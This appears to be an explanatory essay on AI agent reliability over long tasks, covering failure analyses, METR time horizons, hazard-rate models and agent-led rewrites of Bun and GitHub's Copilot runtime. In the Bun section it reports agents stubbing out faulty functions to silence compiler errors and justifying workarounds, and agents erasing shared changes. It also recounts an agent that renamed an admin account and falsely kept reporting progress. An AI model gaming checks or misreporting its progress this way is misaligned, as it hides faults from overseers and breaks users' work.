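An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some kind of response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the fault. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring an earlier state would have fixed the fault in only 35 runs, because it usually restores the same faulty plan.

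### Waiting for Alex Turner

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run that is not one of the 95. It comes from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, through the company chat where to find some code, then download it and start a server.

The agent was using an administrator's account. It renamed that account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex Turner. It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited for an answer. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still reporting that it was waiting. It had downloaded nothing and never changed the account name back.

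Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Waiting for a reply is reasonable after asking the right colleague a question, so most of the 81 turns would look fine if judged one at a time. The agent twice received information that showed its mistake but did not act on it. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

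### How far to trust the study

Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy for each one. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well its judgments agree with those of people using the same instructions, but they did compare its choice of first fault with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. Those labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected because the two labels mark slightly different things.

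The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are older than the ones now leading Vending-Bench 2. Some of the failures were not entirely the agents' fault. In 16 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Nobody can know whether those agents would have corrected themselves with more time.

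### Checking beliefs as well as steps

A belief here is a statement that an agent's later actions rely on, such as "the goods have arrived" or "Alex has my question". Telling the helper to stock the machine is right only if the goods have arrived. A test of single steps usually gives the agent the relevant facts, so it can't show whether the agent would have checked them.

In a long run, an agent therefore needs to check its beliefs against the world regularly. It might look in the storeroom before accusing a supplier, or read the recipient's name before waiting longer for a reply. The kind of voting that worked in the Tower of Hanoi would help little if every voter started from the same false belief.

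Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker that read the overlooked evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the failed runs, and that checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have caught it in 43%. They didn't rerun the agents with these checks, so the percentages are informed guesses.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested a similar idea. Their system divides the work among three roles:

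1. A manager keeps a list of what the task requires and which parts are finished, and sets the next subtask.
2. An executor, which starts afresh each time, carries out that subtask and reports what it did.
3. An auditor inspects the actual files and screens without changing them. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and the manager marks a subtask as finished only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

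All three roles used the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with typed commands, its success rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. The comparison doesn't show how much the auditor alone contributed, because the system also added the manager's list and the fresh starts. But fresh starts alone made agents worse at filling in expense reports, because each copy worked from whatever the last one had left on the screen without checking it.

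The gain was smaller on the long office jobs in OSWorld 2.0, where the success rate rose from 2.8% to 8.3%. An auditor's report that a subtask is unfinished helps only if the executor can finish it.

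## Tasks measured by human working time: does failure build up at a steady rate?

The records of failed runs show where agents went wrong, but not how much more likely failure becomes as tasks get longer. To measure that, researchers need records of successes as well as failures, tasks of many lengths, and a common unit of length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would take to complete it.

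### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent may take much more or less time than the person.

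The tasks mostly involve software and machine-learning research, along with some very short ones. People attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded, METR estimates the time instead. It then runs each agent about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

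Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is one half), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4.

### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. On the enlarged test, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old one.

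The table shows some of the revised horizons. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
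| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the test had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its analysis had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

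METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate.

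This is near the top of what Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

Models did much worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A working-week horizon therefore applies to work whose results someone can check, and we can infer little from it about how models would handle a week spent choosing what to research.

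Multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which may explain part of the rapid growth in those years.

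### What errors in the human times would change

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in those times through to the final results.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would scale every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the number of doublings between any two models the same.

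METR averages the time people took only on successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the trend. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated relative to those of older models, and true growth would be faster than measured.

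### A half-life for agents

The success curve also offers a way to test whether failure builds up at a steady rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed that it does in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord borrowed the idea of a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's success rate halves with every additional T of human working time:

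success rate = 2^(−t/T).

A radioactive atom likewise has a constant chance of decaying at any moment. T is the agent's half-life, which equals the 50% horizon because the success rate is one half when t = T.

This is the multiplication rule with minutes of human work in place of steps. The task length for any required success rate s is therefore

t = T × log₂(1/s).

This gives an 80% horizon of about 0.32 T and a 99% horizon of about 0.014 T, where T is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours but a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes.

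METR's published pairs of horizons don't fit the model well. The 80% horizons in the table, and the 50% horizons for the first two models, come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). All the figures predate the January revision.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 0.18 |
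| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 0.23 |

Every ratio is well below 0.32, so these models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. However, in a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the 50% and 80% horizons both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model got no worse at short tasks.

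### Signs of a falling hazard rate

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve that allows the hazard rate to change:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^κ).

This is the half-life model when κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as t grows; at κ = 0.75, for example, it drops by 16% each time t doubles. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Values of 0.6 to 0.9 imply a ratio of 0.15 to 0.28 between the two horizons, and the ratios for all three of METR's pairs fall in that range.

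Ord accepted the result and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

But another simple model, which doesn't use hazards, also predicts a ratio below 0.32. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt as a contest between an agent and a task. In the simplest version, the agent's strength is T, the task's strength is t, and the agent wins with probability T/(T + t). This is METR's curve with β = 1.

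| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at four times T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 0.32 T | 0.014 T | 6% |
| Falling hazard rate (κ = 0.75) | 0.22 T | 0.0035 T | 14% |
| Contest between agent and task | 0.25 T | 0.010 T | 20% |

All three models predict a 50% success rate for tasks of length T and similar rates for tasks of about that length. They differ most at very high success rates, where failures matter a great deal to a business but are too rare to provide much data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon ranges from about 8 to 35 minutes, depending on the model.

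### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard rate could mean that agents recover from their mistakes. Suppose that in each minute an agent has a 1% chance of introducing an error and a 9% chance of fixing one that is already there. After about half an hour, about 90% of its runs will be free of errors at any given moment. It will then complete about 90% of tasks, whether they take one hour or ten, if it can undo all its errors and the grader looks only at the final result.

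But the success curve would also flatten if no agent ever recovered and some tasks were simply harder than others. Suppose half the tasks of each length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The agent would complete 73% of half-hour tasks, 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, 73% success at half an hour would imply only 8% at four hours. The hazard rate seems to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones.

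Zhao proves that a success curve alone can't separate these explanations. Any METR curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even from tasks whose hazard rates rise. β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of all three published pairs. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varied difficulty, fitting Hamilton's kind of curve gave a κ of 0.53, which would wrongly suggest that hazard rates fall steeply.

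### Running the same task again

Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, its runs on any one task will all have the same result. Zhao notes that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of similar length therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

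Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a 15-minute task four times out of four as to complete an equally difficult hour-long task once. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon.

If the hazard rate falls during a task, four short runs are riskier than one long run of the same total length, because the agent has to get through the riskier early minutes four times. The four-run horizon would so be less than a quarter of the ordinary one. If the hazard rate rises, it would be more than a quarter. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

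According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría measured these horizons on METR's data and found that the four-run horizon was shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of 2.33 on the original tasks and 2.39 on the revised ones. A constant hazard rate would give a factor of 4. In Zhao's model, the measured factors correspond to a κ of about 1.6 within each task, which means the hazard rate rises as the agent works, whereas the success curve seemed to show it falling.

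This conclusion also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a four-hour task is as easy as a comparable one-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models. Each model received the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four, the models did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer.

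Much of the loss came from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version. The rest of the effect was small for one model but clearer for the other. So a longer task can be harder from the first step, and the repeated runs may reflect this rather than a risk that builds up as the agent works. The experiments used artificial problems, so they can't show how large the effect is in METR's tasks.

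The half-life model is therefore a convenient approximation for task lengths near the 50% horizon, but it predicts poorly how short a task must be for an agent to be highly reliable. It is not yet known whether an agent becomes less or more likely to fail as it works through a single task. Finding out would require checking the agent's work at the same point in short and long versions of real tasks.

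### Why longer tasks are harder

METR's results don't directly show what happens when easy tasks are joined. METR avoids long tasks that split trivially into short ones, so ten short maths problems would not count as one long task. A ten-hour task in its collection is supposed to involve something that ten one-hour tasks would not. If an agent completes the one-hour tasks and fails the ten-hour one, it may have failed because of a hard part that the shorter tasks lacked. ChainWorld, which joins existing desktop tasks, comes closer to measuring a composition gap.

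There are at least five plausible reasons why agents do worse on METR's longer tasks, and several may be true at once.

The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks is that these tasks take more steps, each with a small chance of error. This must be part of the explanation, since it applies to people too. But the minutes a person needs for a task don't correspond neatly to the steps an agent takes. Agents also have different time horizons in different kinds of work, which a single error rate can't explain.

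Long runs may also be unfamiliar to agents. Developers probably train models mostly on tasks much shorter than a working day, because short tasks are easier to make and cheaper to run. A model with little practice on long records may handle them badly, and self-conditioning may make its earlier mistakes more likely to recur. Training on longer tasks should help, as it did for the chained maths problems.

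Longer tasks tend to be less clearly defined. A ten-line function is either right or wrong, but a day's work on a program involves design choices that are hard to specify in advance. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks support this explanation, though those tasks don't separate the effect of length from the effect of needing judgment.

Longer tasks may also require narrower expertise. Many of METR's long tasks are about cryptography or machine learning, and someone without practical experience in the field would struggle to start. Today's models know these fields well, so the need for expertise probably explains little of METR's curve, but it could matter more in jobs that depend on a company's unwritten habits.

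Finally, an agent with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to decide how to spend them. It may run one slow experiment when several quick ones would teach it more, or continue with an approach that isn't working. Five-minute tasks rarely require such decisions. An agent could run every experiment correctly and still get a poor result because it planned badly and chose the wrong ones.

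### Must horizons eventually grow without limit?

Some forecasters argue that the horizon should be expected to grow faster than exponentially. If AI systems eventually match or beat people at tasks of every length, their horizon measured against people would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite. So if AI systems reach that point by some date, each doubling must eventually take less time than the one before.

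*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Extending the trend suggested that models would match people's reliability on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027, with considerable uncertainty.

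Hamilton's curves show why the crossing point can move so fast. People's success rate falls more slowly with task length (κ = 0.37) than a typical model's. If the model's κ is 0.75, doubling its 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by nearly four. As the model's κ approaches the human value, this multiplier grows without limit.

However, the argument doesn't apply to METR's own measure, the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, regardless of how often people fail. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI system as capable as METR's human participants would have a finite 50% horizon. A system would have an infinite horizon only if its success rate stayed above 50% however long the task.

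Even if growth must speed up at some point, we can't tell from the argument when. With steady exponential growth, the horizon could cover every task that matters in practice long before it becomes infinite. At the current rate, four doublings would lengthen it from one working week to 16 in a little over 14 months.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress to METR's results and found that the models describe the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future, so the data can't yet show which is right. An early test went against the fastest forecasts. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the accelerating curve in the AI 2027 scenario reached 4 hours by the end of 2025.

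Doubling times have shortened since the original seven months, but not steadily. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the tasks from January 2026, while the November figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These figures come from different tasks and periods, so comparing them doesn't show whether progress has slowed or continued to accelerate.

### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

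AI companies have begun to publish data on the work their own researchers give to agents. These tasks resemble everyday work more than benchmark tasks do, and the results are much less impressive.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it published a study of where its agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

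The difference is greater at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The other ratios Naam gives imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam takes the longer figures in this comparison from an extrapolation based on ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR did not measure them, so the ratios of 33 and 41 could be well off. But an error of a factor of two or three would still leave a large gap.

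Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks with results that a program can grade, while real work is messier. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated METR horizon. If that continues, even an accurate benchmark trend would poorly predict when agents can take over ordinary research work.

Some of the gap may come from requests that an agent can't fulfil, however short they are. Naam also discusses this objection. A request might depend on a file the agent can't open, or on a decision only a manager can make. Suppose an agent has a half-life of three hours on the tasks it can do, but 15% of its tasks are impossible. Its success rate on three-hour tasks would be about 43%, close to the 46% that OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours. Its 80% horizon would be only 16 minutes, compared with 58 minutes if every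 task were possible. If 20% were impossible, its success rate would be below 80% on tasks of any length, so it would have no 80% horizon.

These numbers are only illustrative, but a modest share of requests that an agent cannot complete can make its 80% horizon very short, even if it handles many longer tasks well. In that case, identifying those requests in advance would help more than giving the agent shorter tasks.

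## Whole software projects: rewrites that succeeded and work that is hard to divide

OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Yet in May 2026, an engineer supervising copies of Claude rewrote a large program in 11 days. He thinks the job would have taken three people about a year by hand.

The program was Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript software. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that it had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from releasing memory too early, twice or never. Rust prevents most such mistakes by releasing memory automatically or by having its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) reject the faulty code.

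Jarred Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, bought in December 2025. He now works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in reporting a success, but anyone can inspect Bun's code.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner decided to replace all the Zig code at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. He also decided to keep Bun's existing structure and translate it almost line by line, leaving improvements for later. Agents working on different files therefore didn't have to agree on a new design.

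Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through every data structure and listed how long each piece of memory had to last. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

| Stage | Piece of work | What revealed the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the code | One file | Reviews by other agents |
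| Make it compile | One of about 100 packages | About 16,000 compiler errors |
| Make it run | One of Bun's commands | Crash reports |
| Make it behave like the old version | One test file | Failed tests |

At each stage, one copy of Claude did the work, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Voting, as in the Tower of Hanoi, would not have worked because two good translations of a file rarely match exactly.

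The reviewers caught some errors that the compiler accepted. In one, the new code passed a piece of memory to another library but released it before the library had used it. The library would have used memory that was no longer reserved for it, then released it again.

At the busiest point, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked. Sumner couldn't rely on getting everything right the first time. By the multiplication rule, even if each file had a 99% chance of being perfect, all 1,448 would be perfect only about once in two million attempts. But the agents could use the compiler errors, which averaged about 11 per original file, to locate mistakes. Once the program ran well enough for Sumner to start full test runs on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

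Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. On Linux, the 60,624 tests contained nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun only after every test passed on all six platforms. He also made sure the tests were really running. The whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices.

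### What Sumner had to correct

The agents began to interfere with each other within two minutes of starting on the full set of files. They shared a working folder, and some ran commands that set aside or erased everyone's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and split up to 64 agents among four copies of the project, because giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk.

Joining the translated files was also harder than he expected. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, and he wanted to divide the Rust code into packages that compile faster. But some packages had circular dependencies, which Rust doesn't allow. Agents had to work out where the code causing them should go and move it there. The 16,000 errors appeared only after that.

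When Sumner asked the agents to get all the packages to compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the errors without fixing the functions. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner usually fixed the instructions instead of the code, so that one correction applied to all later work. Agents wrote nearly all the code, but Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and looking for this kind of problem.

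### What got past the tests

By July, users and developers had found 19 things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust leaves out this kind of check in the version that users receive, so the file was never added, and some web pages stopped updating properly during development.

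Another error came from an unfinished step. An agent had replaced a limit of 2,048 with a placeholder of 64 and left a note to put in the right value later, but nobody did. The change cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which wasn't enough for some real projects.

According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, objected that if the tests were good enough to justify trusting a million lines of unreviewed code, they should have caught the bugs in the Zig version. He was partly right, since the tests missed at least 19 new faults. But tests mostly check what a program does in particular situations, and a memory error may cause a crash only when events happen in an unusual order. Sumner was relying on Rust's compiler to prevent those errors. It can't prevent all of them, because about 4% of the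 new code is in sections where Rust relaxes its memory rules, mostly to work with libraries in other languages.

The new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun in an installed copy of Claude Code.

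The new code took longer to reach Bun's other users. Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that no official release contained it by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Before that, Bun had not gone a month without a release since 2022. The number of open proposals for changes from Bun's automated account had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. This suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them, though it doesn't show how many faults the new code had. The 11 days cover the time from the first translated file to passing tests, but not the work of preparing a release.

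### GitHub replaces its program piece by piece

GitHub took the gradual approach that Sumner had rejected when it moved its Copilot runtime, the harness around the models in its programming agent, from TypeScript to Rust. The move took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

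According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the engineers divided the work into 128 sets of changes and could test and review each set before adding it to the product. They used N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code in other languages, to run the old and new parts together, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout the rewrite.

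GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the rewrite and agents wrote most of the code, for about $120,000, but his colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Even so, no human read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 sets of changes contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot to review carefully.

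The gradual approach limits how much can go wrong at once. When a new part fails, the fault is probably in the latest changes, and the engineers can go back to the old part. Simon's watchmaker Hora gained the same advantage from stable subassemblies. However, the engineers must build and maintain the connections between old and new code until the rewrite is over.

### Why a rewrite is easy to divide

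In most software projects, people have to decide what the program should do, but in a rewrite the old program already shows this in great detail. An agent translating a file can look up what the old code did, even if it knows little about the rest of the project.

Errors also tend to show up quickly. A compiler gives the file and line where it found a problem, and a failed test shows which behaviour changed. An agent running a simulated vending machine had no such help when it misread a delivery date.

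Speed itself makes a rewrite easier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how an ordinary rewrite overruns. A team expects to need nine months, but meanwhile other developers add features to the old program, so after nine months there are another six months of work. If every month of development adds two-thirds of a month of rewriting, the total is

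9 + 6 + 4 + … = 9 / (1 − 2/3) = 27 months.

A team that worked 30 times as fast would finish the original nine months of work in nine days. The new features from those nine days would add only about five hours of work.

A rewrite is harder to check when the tests don't cover everything that users depend on. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a rewrite of the service that customers' programs use to communicate with Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But customers may rely on quirks of the old service that nobody had tested, so the engineers used the old service as the standard, and teams of agents found and fixed differences between it and the new one. This works only while the old version is running, and it can't reveal differences in situations that nobody tries.

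*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. Companies have less reason to write about rewrites they abandoned, so these examples show that such projects can succeed but not how often they do.

### A project as more than its tasks

Steve Newman, who helped create Google Docs, argues in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts) that large projects don't divide neatly. A programmer who finishes one part also learns more about the whole. They may find a handy way to test the program or notice something odd in the data. After twenty small discoveries like these, they may decide to change the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody connects the discoveries.

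Newman compares two projects of his own. In 2005, he and two friends built Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, or one person-year. Newman built the server that stored the documents, Claudia Carpenter made the toolbar and other controls, and Sam Schillace made the web page that connected everything. Some of the work was hard, such as combining changes when several people edited a document at once. But each of them could keep the whole system in mind, and they solved problems as they came up without worrying much about the long term.

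Newman's next company, Scalyr, needed about 100 person-years of work. Its product searched huge quantities of computer records across thousands of servers. Faults appeared too quickly to fix one at a time, so the engineers had to spot patterns and find a single change that would prevent a whole class of faults. When the company's largest customer left, the team spent months deciding what to do, then several years building on a minor detail of the original product. Newman says his experience at Writely would not have prepared him for any of this. He therefore expects AI systems that can complete one-year projects will still struggle with much larger ones.

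Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three person-years, three times as much work as Writely. An agent team can handle a project of that size when the work divides well. But the rewrite avoided most of what made Scalyr hard, because five years of earlier decisions were already in the old code and its tests. Choosing Rust took the kind of judgment Newman describes, since that one change removed the need for many individual repairs. Sumner made that decision, although Claude's speed made it practical.

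The rewrite also suggests a partial answer to the problem of lost memories. When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions, and every later agent benefited. Lessons can therefore outlast the agents that learn them if someone, usually Sumner in Bun's case, recognises them and writes them down. A better test of Newman's argument would be to have a team of agents build a new product and decide for itself when to change course.

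Newman wrote when the best models had a time horizon of about two hours. He estimated that they would reach 100 person-years around 2035, or in the early 2030s if progress sped up. Getting from one working week to 100 person-years takes about 12 doublings, which would take less than four years at the latest rate. But this assumes that the trend continues through the range where Newman expects new skills to matter.

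### When the missing piece is in someone's head

Epoch AI makes a similar argument about much smaller tasks. Language models write emails well and quickly, but people still write most of their own. To answer an email about a possible job, a model needs information about whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it needs the details of what the two people said.

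Some of the missing information is easy to supply, for instance by giving the model access to a calendar. What people said in a meeting is much harder to supply, because recording everyone's conversations would raise serious privacy problems. Writing the email is easy, but it depends on other parts of the person's work that the model has no access to.

In the same essay, Epoch AI argues that a machine that could do every one-second task wouldn't necessarily be able to do every job, even though any long job consists of one-second actions. It reasons that each tiny task would depend on a great deal of context, and that when the final result was bad, it would be hard to tell which of the thousands of actions was at fault.

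Both problems were unusually mild in the Bun rewrite. The old file and the guides gave each agent most of the context it needed, and the compiler and tests helped locate faults. Dividing the work still caused errors where context was missing. The agent that wrote 64 as a placeholder left it for a later stage to replace with the right value, but the agents in that stage never did.

### Handing over neighbouring steps

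In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues build an economic model of this kind of dependence. They treat production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person then checks the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, which the researchers call a chain. Each result then passes straight to the next step, and a person checks only the last one.

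Their example is a data scientist who chooses a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI might do the three middle steps as one chain. The data scientist would then check the report, but not the data or the analysis separately.

A longer chain saves checks but is more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose that a check takes c minutes and always reveals whether the result is right, and that after a failure AI repeats the whole chain. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the chain needs an average of 1/(p₁ × … × pₖ) attempts. The average human time is therefore

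c / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ).

A hypothetical job has six steps that each take a person 30 minutes, or three hours in all. AI can do three of them, each with a 90% chance of success. If those three steps are consecutive, all three succeed 72.9% of the time. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, each AI step needs its own check. The table shows the average human time for the whole job.

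| Time per check | Three AI steps in a row | AI steps alternating with human steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 117 minutes | 157 minutes |
| 28 minutes | 128 minutes | 180 minutes, without using AI |

If each check took 28 minutes, a single AI step would take 31 minutes of human time on average, which is longer than doing it by hand. When the same three steps come one after another, using AI saves 52 minutes. Counting the steps that AI can do would miss this difference.

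The arrangement also affects how much a better model helps. If each check takes 28 minutes, AI becomes worth using on the three neighbouring steps once it succeeds at each about 68% of the time, but on scattered steps it has to reach 93%. Improving from 70% to 90% would therefore save nothing on the scattered steps, while improving slightly more, to 93%, would make AI worth using there. Demirer and colleagues expect real productivity gains to come in similar jumps, as companies reorganise work around longer chains.

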